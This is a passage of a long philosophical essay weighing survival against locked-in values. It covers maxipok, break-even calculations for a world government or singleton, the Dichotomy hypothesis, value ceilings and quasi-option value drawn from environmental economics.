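The most doubtful assumption is that the factors multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill support it by comparing a good future to a good life. Someone with good health, money and close friends but severe depression may have a life much closer to average than to exceptionally good. This suggests that success in one area can't fully make up for failure in another. But few people would say that such a life had lost nine-tenths of its value, and in the model a single mistake does so much damage only if it causes a loss of about that size.

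### In what sense could frozen values be mistaken?

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes or wants. On this view, frozen values are mistaken if they don't fit those facts. Williams assumes realism and writes mainly for other realists. He accepts that someone who rejects realism could dismiss every catastrophe on his list.

He may be conceding too much, because some possible mistakes are about ordinary facts. Suppose a society disapproves of causing pain but believes that chickens can't feel any. If chickens can feel pain, the society is mistaken about them, whether or not there are moral facts.

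Anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts, can also make sense of moral mistakes. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. Your present values can't then be mistaken, and you would have every reason to freeze them if you could. Anyone who disagreed with you would have just as much reason to stop you. On a more sophisticated kind, which Forethought also discusses, the better outcome is the one that an idealised version of you would prefer, perhaps after learning more and removing inconsistencies. You could then freeze a value that you would have rejected after more thought.

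In a related account, the philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, but that people can still speak of moral truth and error. In his view, suspecting that your judgement is wrong means suspecting that you would abandon it if you became better informed, more imaginative or more consistent. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley, 2018) explains this with a series of imaginary observers. When you doubt your opinion of the Iraq war, you allow that an observer you admire might disagree with you. That observer may admire another, who may admire yet another, and the series may or may not end with an observer who sees no room for improvement.

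Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), objects that Blackburn's account doesn't cover every kind of error. A perfectly consistent Caligula might approve of torture and keep approving of it after every change he considered an improvement. The rest of us can say he is wrong. But Egan argues that, on this account, none of us can suspect that we are wrong in the same way, because suspecting that a belief is wrong just means suspecting that it wouldn't survive improvement. Blackburn replied that a real improvement might be one the person couldn't recognise. Bex-Priestley agrees with Egan that the account has this limit, but sees no harm in it.

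The dispute is about beliefs that would survive every change their holders would welcome. People have only just begun to think about digital minds, so nobody can be confident that present beliefs about them would survive such changes. An anti-realist like Blackburn can therefore fear freezing present values for much the same reason as a realist. But anti-realism weakens the case for openness in one respect. If there is no single truth to find, people with different starting points may improve in different directions, and an open future could end up far from anything you would have endorsed.

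### Does history show moral progress?

Williams's historical argument judges past societies by present standards, and almost any society that judged its ancestors by its own standards would think they had been worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this problem in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008). If people measure progress by closeness to their own views, even values that changed at random will seem to have improved.

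Moral progress here means change towards the correct values, if there are any, or otherwise towards values that people would endorse with more knowledge and thought. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) reviews other criteria that philosophers have used. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares two theories of how values change. He imagines a culture with 26 values, such as its support for racial equality, each of which can vary from −1 to +1. On the random walk theory, these values wander without direction, while on the arc of history theory they tend to move towards the correct levels, slowly and with setbacks.

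A random walk in values can look like progress. Suppose each value moves up or down by 0.1 at random every century. A typical value would have been about 0.1 away from its present level one century ago, 0.2 away four centuries ago and 0.3 away nine centuries ago. People looking back would see past values getting steadily closer to their own, even though the changes were random.

Schwitzgebel thinks historians could in principle test the two theories by surveying the values of many cultures over centuries or millennia. If the arc theory is true, cultures that hold certain values should tend to keep them, and cultures far from those values should tend to move closer. If values follow a random walk, no value should be hard to abandon, and trends in different cultures should go in different directions. One of his readers pointed out that a random walk with momentum, in which a value that has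 begun to move one way tends to keep going, would look like an arc within a single culture. Schwitzgebel agreed and said that comparing cultures might work better for this reason.

Even if values have clearly moved in one direction, that might not be moral progress. Liberal values may have spread because they help industrial economies to grow, in which case they might not last once machines do all the work. They may also have spread through pressure from powerful countries. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president received a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the American government. The more hopeful explanation is that people reasoned their way to better views, but *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) finds that the available evidence doesn't support this.

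Yudkowsky replies to the sceptics that people can imagine someone with better moral views than their own, which they couldn't do if they merely regarded their own views as the standard. He was unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, for example, and could easily imagine a future civilisation that knew chimpanzees were people and condemned him for not having seen it. He admits that this shows only that people have an idea of moral progress, not that any has happened.

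If values do change at random, there is much less reason to leave them open to change. A realist could not expect another thousand years of drift to bring values closer to the truth, and someone who simply liked present values would want the drift to stop. Williams's calculation would still hold, because it doesn't use the historical record. But it shows only that present values probably contain mistakes, and later people might add new ones instead of correcting them.

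### Would a decent world be good enough?

Someone might accept that frozen values would contain mistakes and still be happy with the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or beyond, and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings hardly suffer. If a singleton could guarantee such a world, it might seem reckless to risk losing it for something better.

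Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. If a 50–50 gamble between extinction and the best future humanity could realistically achieve would be better than a given future, that future is worth less than half as much as the best one. It is hard to believe that such a gamble could be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and they acknowledge that their view isn't intuitively obvious. They add that taking the gamble might be wrong even if it were better in this sense.

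They nevertheless conclude that common-sense utopia probably falls far short, largely because it is so small. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has a low upper limit, a much smaller civilisation might come close to it.

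People living in a world with frozen values might never notice that anything was missing. Many oppressed groups won their rights by protesting and going on strike, but chickens and people who were never born can't do this. Minds designed to be content, whether human or digital, might be satisfied with a mediocre world.

Common-sense utopia is a poor guide to what would happen if people froze their values today. It has almost no suffering among animals or artificial beings, so its inhabitants have already dealt with much of what might be wrong with factory farming and the treatment of digital minds. Present-day values still permit factory farming and give software no rights. Anyone who wants to freeze a decent world would first have to allow time for much moral change.

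## When does a gain in survival outweigh a worse future?

A safer future with worse values is worth choosing only if the gain in safety outweighs the loss in value. William MacAskill and Assadi describe a case in *Beyond Existential Risk* where it doesn't. In this bioweapons case, which they call Strong World Government, uniting the world removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable.

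### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe if people carry on as they are, and let K₀ be the expected value of the future if they avoid one. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if people take the action. If the future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

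(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The part before the plus sign, the action's existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it, the trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future will be if there is no catastrophe. If the future without a world government is worth 1, uniting has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1, or +0.01, and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. Together they lower the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

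The size of the future doesn't affect this comparison, because if the future were a trillion times more valuable, both impacts would be a trillion times larger. Bostrom's huge estimates of the number of future people can show that preventing extinction matters more than ordinary good deeds, but not that it matters more than a permanent change in how good the future is.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, and the area under it is the total value of the future. Extinction cuts the curve off at a certain date, while a permanent 5% loss of value lowers the whole curve by 5%. Ord adds that the method covers only the part of morality concerned with value. It can't settle whether a world government would violate people's freedoms, or whether anyone has the right to impose one.

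### The break-even loss

Suppose a world government raises the chance of survival from P₀ to P₁ but lowers the value of the future by a fraction L. Uniting and staying apart are equally good when P₁ × (1 − L) = P₀. The break-even loss is therefore

L = 1 − P₀/P₁

In Strong World Government this is 1 − 0.99/1, or 1%, so a loss of 5% is five times too high.

But the case covers only one century of danger. If bioterrorism posed a 1% risk of extinction in each of the next ten centuries and then stopped being a threat, humanity would have a 90.4% chance of surviving it. A government that removed the risk for all ten centuries would be worth losing up to 9.6% of the future's value. A 5% loss would be worth accepting if the danger would otherwise last six centuries or more.

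If the danger never ends, the chance of surviving forever is zero with or without the government, so the formula has to use the expected value of the future instead of the chance of survival. In the Simple Model, where every century has the same value, a permanent risk of 1% per century makes the future worth 99 centuries of human life. Cutting the risk to 0.1% makes it worth 999. The gain in survival therefore outweighs the worse future if the government reduces the value of each century by less than 1 − 99/999, or about 90%.

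| Risk without a singleton | Risk with one | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for one century, then none | None | 1% |
| 1% per century for 10 centuries, then none | None | 9.6% |
| 1% per century for 100 centuries, then none | None | 63% |
| 1% per century forever | 0.5% per century forever | 50% |
| 1% per century forever | 0.1% per century forever | 90% |

The rows in which the risk ends assume that the safe period afterwards is long enough to contain almost all of the future's value.

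These figures weaken Strong World Government as an argument against a lasting singleton. A government that controlled its citizens more tightly forever would probably also protect them for more than one century, but the example weighs the permanent harm against only one century of benefit. It still shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer, which is enough for MacAskill and Assadi's argument.

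The figures also pose a problem for supporters of an early singleton. If a singleton would certainly bring lasting safety, the break-even loss is the chance that humanity would never reach safety without one. A break-even loss of around 90% therefore assumes that wealth, treaties and protective technology would almost certainly all fail. The figure is lower if the time of perils would end within a few centuries without a singleton, though it could still be substantial if the risk is high. At a risk of one in six per century, the break-even loss is 17% if the danger lasts one century and 60% if it lasts five.

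A singleton's own dangers lower the break-even loss further. In the earlier example, creating the singleton carries a 5% risk of extinction, and its later failures add 1% per century. In the Simple Model, the future is worth about 85 centuries of human life with this singleton and 49 without it, so the break-even loss is 42%.

People who have thought hard about the risk of extinction disagree widely about its size. In Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, one participant put the chance that intelligent life from Earth goes extinct this century at much less than 1%, partly because AI systems would probably survive a disaster they had caused. MacAskill guessed 1% to 5% for reaching a point of no return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, estimated a risk of about 90% from superintelligent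 AI unless the world stops companies from building it. On each estimate, removing the risk would justify losing up to the same percentage of the future's value.

The same reasoning can justify risking extinction for a better future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare one such 50–50 gamble with a common-sense utopia. *No easy eutopia* also considers a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. By the formula, avoiding that gamble would be worth losing up to 40% of the future's value.

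### If the open future keeps improving

So far, we have assumed that value stays constant from one century to the next, both with a singleton and without one. But a lock-in might prevent improvements. *High risk, low reward* includes a model in which the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third is worth three times as much, and so on. With a constant risk of r per century, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r², which is 9,900v at a risk of 1%. A locked-in future with a risk of 0.1% and no improvement is worth 999v. The improving future is therefore worth about ten times as much, even though its risk per century is ten times as high.

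If the singleton's future improves at the same rate, it is worth 999,000v, and the break-even loss rises to 99%. Growth makes distant centuries the most valuable, and a dangerous world is unlikely to reach them. Growth is therefore a reason to prefer openness only to the extent that a lock-in would prevent that growth. A singleton with frozen values might still cure diseases and settle other planets, but it would never correct a mistake in those values.

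Even slow growth can offset a much higher risk if it compounds forever. If each century on the open path were worth 0.91% more than the one before, that path would have the same expected value as a frozen one with a tenth of the risk. At just over 1% per century, its expected value would be infinite, because the value of each century would rise faster than the chance of reaching it fell. Thorstad thinks such endless growth is implausible. For comparison, he notes that average income growing by 2.1% a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

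A single lasting improvement is more plausible. To match a frozen future with a tenth of the risk, an open future would have to become about ten times as valuable straight away. If the improvement took 100 centuries to arrive, the future would have to become about 26 times as valuable, because humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting that long. In the earlier model, where the elements of a good future multiply together, correcting one serious moral mistake made the future nine times better. That would almost be enough if people corrected the mistake quickly, but far too little if they took 100 centuries.

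Ord also considers changes that raise or lower the value of every moment by a fixed amount rather than a percentage. If life eventually becomes 100 times as valuable as it is now, a government that always does harm equal to 5% of today's value will reduce the value of those later times by only 0.05%. Ord isn't sure how common fixed changes are, and an authoritarian government would probably do more harm if it had more people to control.

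### Dichotomy

Maxipok could be right despite this arithmetic if a permanent 5% loss were practically impossible. Bostrom suggested something similar in a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*. He said the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between.

MacAskill and Assadi call a precise version of this idea Dichotomy. It holds that almost all possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with some very high value, and that no action can move the future outside them. They accept that if this is true, and if differences within each cluster are comparatively small, the best actions will be among those that most reduce existential risk.

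Under Dichotomy, the world government might create a 5% chance that a less diverse, more authoritarian world would end up in the near-worthless cluster, because it couldn't make the future 5% worse. The expected value of uniting would still be 0.95, but uniting would now raise the total existential risk from 1% to 5%, so following maxipok would lead to the right choice, which is to stay apart.

### Would decent civilisations end up near the best?

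One reason to believe Dichotomy is that good civilisations might keep getting better until they were close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough, while those that stay far enough away escape. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%.

Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator with secure control of the world. The world's future would depend on what the dictator wanted, which could be almost anything. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or, if that knowledge would be motivating, could avoid learning it in order to keep the same goals. Evolutionary pressure wouldn't force such a ruler to change. In a freer world, people who understood this pressure might cooperate to resist it.

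An argument from economics is more hopeful. People soon run out of good ways to spend money on themselves, but they can always do more good for others. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 1,000 × ln(x) + y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. One more unit spent on themselves adds 1,000/x, and one more unit spent on doing good always adds 1, so they will spend their first 1,000 units on themselves and the rest on doing good. With 2,000 units, half goes to doing good, and with a million units, 99.9% does. If future people are immensely rich, even a weak wish to do good could lead them to spend most of their resources on it.

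MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied. A person might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect star systems the way other people collect stamps. One person who wants to be the richest alive needs only a limited amount of wealth, but if many people want this, they can compete for more wealth forever. People might also spend their fortunes on mistaken moral goals, such as filling the universe with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

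Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that trade could make up for some of this disagreement. Even if only some people come to care about the right things, they might get most of what they want by bargaining with the others. According to the essay, this is the most likely route to a very good future if such futures are hard to reach, but it works only under the right conditions. Dichotomy would hold only if those conditions arose in almost every future that avoids catastrophe.

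### Does value have a ceiling?

Very good futures might also be easy to reach because there is a limit to how good things can get. For example, suppose the value of a world is w/(w + 1,000), where w is its total wellbeing, and w is 1 for the present world. The present world then scores about 0.001, a future with a million times as much wellbeing scores 0.999, and one with a billion times as much scores 0.999999. Almost every large, happy civilisation is then about equally good, so survival matters most.

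A ceiling on value would match most people's reluctance to gamble with a wonderful world. MacAskill said in Tremlett's symposium that he would find it problematic to give up a guaranteed utopia in our solar system for a 10% chance of one 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. If value grew in proportion to size, the gamble would have twice the expected value of the guaranteed utopia. He added that views with a ceiling also have serious problems, and that he had no theory he was excited about.

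For one thing, the ceiling can't be too low or too high. If the 1,000 in the formula were 1, the present world would already score 0.5, and even the best possible future could only double that. If it were a trillion, a future a million times better than the present would score only one in a million, and scores would again vary widely between futures.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe would also make the importance of our actions depend on what happened in other times and places. Saving humanity would matter less if ancient Egypt had been happier than historians think, or if a distant galaxy were full of contented aliens. If the universe already contained an enormous amount of wellbeing, humanity could change the total only slightly. For such a small change, the value added would be almost proportional to the wellbeing added, even with a ceiling, so a future twice as big would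 again be almost twice as good.

MacAskill and Assadi raise a more serious problem by imagining a solar system full of beings who suffer horribly throughout very long lives. Making this population ten times larger seems to make the future about ten times worse, so there is apparently no limit to how bad a future can be. Bad futures would then vary too widely to form a single cluster, and making a bad future less bad could matter more than preventing extinction.

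If a utopia in one solar system is close to the ceiling, this asymmetry can make survival look bad. People could eventually reach about 10²² star systems, so a future that filled them all with suffering would be bad on a far greater scale than any future could be good. Any chance of such a future above one in 10²² would give humanity's survival a negative expected value. Someone who accepted this view might try to bring about extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

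### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of matter and energy were thousands of times better than almost anything else people were likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If happiness is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that produced as much happiness as possible from each unit of energy. Any other civilisation would look almost worthless compared with one that filled the universe with valorium.

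People will choose how to use their resources, so the best use has to be compared with the other uses they are likely to choose. Even if nearly all possible arrangements of matter have no value, it doesn't follow that nearly all futures are worthless. Nearly all possible arrangements of metal fail to make a working car, but car companies still make cars because they choose how to arrange the metal.

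Some evidence suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described a similar bliss during epileptic seizures. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

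Research on perception suggests smaller differences. The intensity of what people see, hear and feel tends to rise with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds only a fixed amount. Pleasant feelings may follow the same pattern. But even if they do within each kind of experience, some kinds, such as holding your newborn child, could still be far better than others, such as eating ice cream.

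MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a test in which you choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Three days is about one 1,200th of ten years, so if you prefer the ten good years, you don't seem to believe that the best possible experience is 1,200 times better than the best you have known.

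People may be unable to imagine such an experience because there was little selection pressure for humans to be capable of it. Being killed can end an animal's chances of having offspring within minutes, but nothing can improve those chances as much as quickly. This would explain why intense pain is easier to cause than intense joy. Minds with a different evolutionary history might be capable of much greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about whether the best uses are far better than all others.

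### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium is thousands of times better than anything else, the value of the future could be almost anywhere between zero and the maximum, because different groups may control different parts of the universe. If the groups that make valorium control 30% of all resources, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. One person may also divide their wealth between valorium and other things. Giving better values slightly more influence before people settle space would therefore make the future slightly better.

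One online reader replied that dividing resources among a huge number of groups might make Dichotomy more plausible. The good and bad groups would average out, so most futures in which humanity survived would have about the same value, and surviving until the division would matter most. This is a fair point if each group's values are largely a matter of chance. But a common influence, such as the rules for claiming star systems or the design of the first AI systems, could shift the average.

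The argument from divided resources is also weaker for a singleton, because an authority that imposed one set of values everywhere would leave no other groups to make valorium. The future would then be close to the best if those values were right, but could be close to worthless if they were wrong. A singleton that let its members pursue different aims would make outcomes between these extremes possible again.

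MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is about uncertainty. Nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true, and if we average a distribution of futures that has two separate clusters with one that doesn't, some probability falls in the middle. In Strong World Government, suppose uniting gains 0.01 if Dichotomy is true, because a safe civilisation would end up near the best future anyway, and loses 0.04 if it is false. Uniting then has the higher expected value only if Dichotomy is more than 80% likely.

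This calculation assumes that the best futures are equally good whether or not Dichotomy is true. If they were much better with Dichotomy true, a lower probability of Dichotomy would be enough. At a probability of 50%, they would have to be more than four times as good, and at 10%, more than 36 times as good.

MacAskill and Assadi see little reason to expect this if Dichotomy depends on civilisations converging or on a ceiling to value. It is more plausible if Dichotomy depends on valorium, since some ways of comparing moral theories make the best futures better when valorium is extraordinarily good. But on those comparisons, a theory would count for more the better it takes valorium to be, whether 100,000 or ten billion times better than ordinary uses. Unless people's confidence in these theories fell as fast as the value of valorium rose, the most extreme theories would dominate every decision,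 and the expected value might not be finite.

### Could the damage fade?

Another defence of maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. Extinction is permanent, but even a world war or a global dictatorship might make no difference after a million years. If the harm from the world government affected less than a fifth of the future's value, a 5% loss in that part would reduce the total by less than 1%, and uniting would be the better choice.

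In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that efforts to improve values and institutions would wash out in this way unless some kind of lock-in occurred. MacAskill replied that AGI and space settlement made lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. MacAskill also suggested that smaller changes could have permanent effects indirectly. For example, an early law on the rights of digital minds might not last but could influence a later one that does.

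If the effects of everything except extinction do fade in the long run, the argument supports the narrower survival-first rule rather than maxipok. The survival-first rule counts only the survival of human-originating civilisation. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this rule would give little reason to work on AI alignment, because a civilisation of machines that had wiped out humanity would still have a human origin.

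### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Locking in terrible values would itself be an existential catastrophe, so maxipok already forbids it. Bostrom, for example, imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants, and he counts the danger of choosing a dismally flawed one as an existential risk. Defenders of maxipok often say the same of bad values in general, but the rule forbids only drastic losses. Greaves suggests setting the threshold at a loss of 90% of the future's expected value, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and a 5% loss is far below either. Even with a threshold of 50%, following maxipok would still mean accepting a permanent loss of 49% in exchange for the slightest reduction in existential risk.

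A better defence is that maxipok is only a rule of thumb. The precise version that MacAskill and Assadi reject is stronger than Bostrom's, and a single hypothetical case doesn't provide a better rule. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom observed that one can weaken a principle until it is almost certainly correct, but that the result is something like "do what is best", which doesn't help anyone decide. MacAskill and Assadi offer some practical alternatives, such as requiring countries to renew major treaties regularly and delaying claims on resources in space, but they don't show that these would do more good than the same effort spent on preventing catastrophes.

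Maxipok might also need only a weaker form of Dichotomy. The online reader who defended maxipok as a rule of thumb suggested that most lock-ins with predictable bad effects would leave humanity with less than 10% of what it could otherwise have achieved. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, and maxipok would usually be the right rule for dealing with them. This view allows for exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between good and bad groups, and it makes Strong World Government an unusual case. But no one has shown that moderate losses are rare.

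Survival is also easier to agree on than the values that should follow it. China, Russia and the United States might all promise not to do anything that could end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values should shape the rest of history. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philosopher, said in Tremlett's symposium that he roughly shares the cynical view that efforts to change humanity's long-term path are power grabs by people with particular values.

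MacAskill agreed that more people would support preventing extinction, but he thought this was a reason to work on other things. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to reduce by a tenth of a percentage point the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He expected some of this concern to turn into action as the dangers became clearer, whereas hardly anyone was trying to ensure that people use distant star systems well. Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for small decisions, such as which safety measures to fund, could show what a country would pay to avoid extinction.

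Broad agreement on survival wouldn't necessarily make a singleton easier to create. In Strong World Government, every country could want to prevent bioterrorism and still refuse to give up its independence.

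## What is the option to change course worth?

A generation that locks in its values gives up the chance to choose better ones later. Economists worked out how to value such a chance in the 1970s, while studying what to do with wild land.

### Forests, farms and roads

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when development would be irreversible and people would later learn more about the land's value in its natural state. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. All three found that planners who replace every uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

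Suppose a planner can clear a forest for farming now, or keep it and decide later. The farm would yield 80 now and 120 later. The forest would yield 20 now, and later it would yield 300 if its plants turn out to contain useful medicines or 40 if they don't, with equal probability.

| Choice | Value now | Value later | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Keep the forest for good | 20 | 300 or 40 | 190 |
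| Keep it, study the plants, then choose | 20 | 300 or 120 | 230 |

A planner who compares only the first two rows will clear the forest. The third row is better than both, because the planner can wait for the results and clear the forest only if the plants are useless.

Quasi-option value is the expected gain from delaying an irreversible choice when people will learn more before they have to make it. Let F be the later value of the forest and D the later value of the farm. With E for the average over everything the planner might learn, the two-period formula is

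E[max(F, D)] − max(E[F], E[D])

The first term is the expected result of learning first and then choosing the better option. The second is the expected result of choosing beforehand whichever option looks better on average. In the example, the difference is 210 − 170, or 40. It can't be negative, since a planner who learns something can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

According to the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If nothing can resolve the uncertainty, there is no reason to wait. The few attempts to measure quasi-option value have given very different results. For tropical forests in Costa Rica, it mattered less than ordinary questions about the forests' value. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to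 learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it can never get back, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. Waiting to choose humanity's values carries the same kind of risk, because humanity could go extinct first.

### Waiting to invest

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business. In their model, a firm can build a factory now or wait until it knows the price of the product. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares this model with the one about wilderness.

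Suppose the factory costs £10 million and would earn £1 million this year. From next year it would earn either £1.5 million or £0.5 million a year forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now gives an expected profit of £1 million, so the factory passes a simple profit test. But by waiting a year and building only if earnings will be £1.5 million, the firm can expect a profit of just under £3 million in today's money. Building now gives up the option to wait, which is worth almost £2 million, and Dixit and Pindyck argue that firms should count this loss as part of the cost of investing.

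Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger (2013) shows in *What's the Option?* that the two can differ. In the forest example, quasi-option value is 40, which is what learning is worth to a planner who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 30, which is how much more waiting is worth than clearing the forest immediately. Their measure is the more useful guide to when humanity should choose its values, because it subtracts what people lose by waiting.

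Traeger also identifies a "simple option value", which is the benefit of being able to act later even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Someone who compares locking in values now only with leaving them open forever overlooks this benefit, because people could also lock them in next century.

### Waiting to choose values

Suppose people are 60% confident in value system A and 40% confident in value system B, and one of the two is right. Locking in the right one makes the future worth 100, and locking in the wrong one makes it worth 20. Extinction is worth nothing. If people lock in A now, the expected value is

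0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

Locking in B would give only 52, so A is the better choice for anyone who has to decide immediately. If people wait and are certain to learn which system is right, the future is worth 100, provided they survive. Waiting is therefore better if it adds less than a 32% chance of extinction. This is the earlier break-even calculation with a loss of 32%.

The threshold falls quickly if learning is unreliable. Suppose people have only a 50% chance of finding the answer and will lock in A if they fail. Waiting is then worth 84 if they survive, and the most risk worth accepting is about 19%. Suppose also that those in power act on the answer only half the time, and otherwise lock in A. Waiting then has a 25% chance of changing the outcome and is worth 76 if people survive, so the threshold is about 10.5%.

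If locking in A would remove all risk of extinction, these thresholds also determine how long it is worth waiting.

| Chance that people learn the answer and act on it | Highest risk worth accepting | Longest wait at a risk of one in six per century | Longest wait at 1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 2.1 centuries | 38 centuries |
| 50% | 19% | 1.2 centuries | 21 centuries |
| 25% | 10.5% | 0.6 centuries | 11 centuries |

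At Ord's estimate of the present risk, even people who were certain to find the answer should search for only about two centuries. If the risk were 1% per century, they could take almost four thousand years.

Learning is also worthless if it can't change the decision. Suppose research will move people's confidence in A from 60% to either 52% or 68%, with equal probability. They will lock in A in both cases, so the expected value is still 68. If the research would instead move their confidence to either 40% or 80%, they would switch to B at 40%, and the expected value would rise to 76.

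The value of waiting depends just as much on how bad the wrong system would be. If the wrong system still made the future worth 90, locking in A would have an expected value of 96, and no amount of learning would justify a risk of extinction above 4%. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for people who think a mistaken lock-in would waste most of the future.

All of this assumes that people who learn nothing, or ignore what they learn, will fall back on A, but later rulers might do something worse. In the case where the threshold was 10.5%, suppose that rulers who ignore the answer impose values that make the future worth 36. Waiting is then worth 68, the same as locking in A now, so no extra risk of extinction is worth taking. Quasi-option value can't be negative for someone who will make the later choice personally and still has the same aims, but it can be negative if other people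 will choose.

### Where the option belongs in the calculation

A correct expected-value calculation already includes the option to change course. The advantage of waiting is the difference between 100 and 68, and adding a bonus for openness would count that advantage twice. The OECD similarly says that forests don't have a quasi-option value in addition to their other benefits. Quasi-option value is a reminder to include waiting among the choices and to assume that people will use what they learn.

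Someone could still calculate expected values without including the option, by comparing only A at 68 with B at 52. The narrower survival-first rule always excludes it, because the rule depends only on whether humanity survives, not on what happens afterward. If waiting carried a 1% risk of extinction and locking in A carried none, the rule would require locking in A, even though waiting would have an expected value of 99. This would be true even if people were only 51% confident in A.

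### When the prospect of learning does not favour flexibility

People who expect to learn more do not always keep more options open. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares people who face the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision.

Expecting to learn more never makes an all-or-nothing irreversible choice more attractive. The choice leaves no later decision for the information to improve, so its value stays the same, while the value of waiting rises or stays the same. Epstein found a similar result for a planner who can turn any fraction of an area of farmland into roads. The more the planner expects to learn about the value of farms and roads, the less farmland they pave.

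Saving money can work differently. In Epstein's model, a person divides their wealth among three periods of spending. Savings earn a known return at first and an uncertain return later, and the person may learn something about the later return before deciding how much to keep invested. Spending is irreversible, so saving more keeps more options open. A person who expects good information has a reason to save more so they can use it. But they also expect to make better decisions with whatever they save, so they can worry less about the future and spend more now.

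Which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how much people dislike the risk of proportional changes in their spending. At a level of 1, the pleasure of doubling your spending equals the pain of halving it, and the two effects cancel. Above 1, the pain is greater, and the prospect of learning makes people save less.

For example, suppose savings keep their value in the first period, and then either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. A person with a relative risk aversion of 2 who gives every period equal weight saves 71.1% of their wealth at first if they won't learn the return in advance, and 70.3% if they will. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the figures are 71.9% and 73.8%.

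Later work has disputed how common such exceptions are. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) concluded that, for small risks, expected scientific progress justifies doing more now to prevent possible damage only if people's "prudence", which measures how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For the preferences in Epstein's savings model, this again means a relative risk aversion below 1.

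Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. They also dispute another of Epstein's exceptions, in which a firm must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Epstein found that expecting better information might make the firm buy either more machines or fewer. Narain and colleagues point out that buying more machines can be the more flexible choice, because if workers can't easily replace machines, a firm with more machines can vary its output more widely. When they measure flexibility by this range of output, learning favours flexibility in this case too.

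They accept that the savings model is a real exception but consider it a special case. It arises when people care more about steady spending than about the total benefit over time. Their simulations suggest that this preference, not risk aversion itself, causes the exception.

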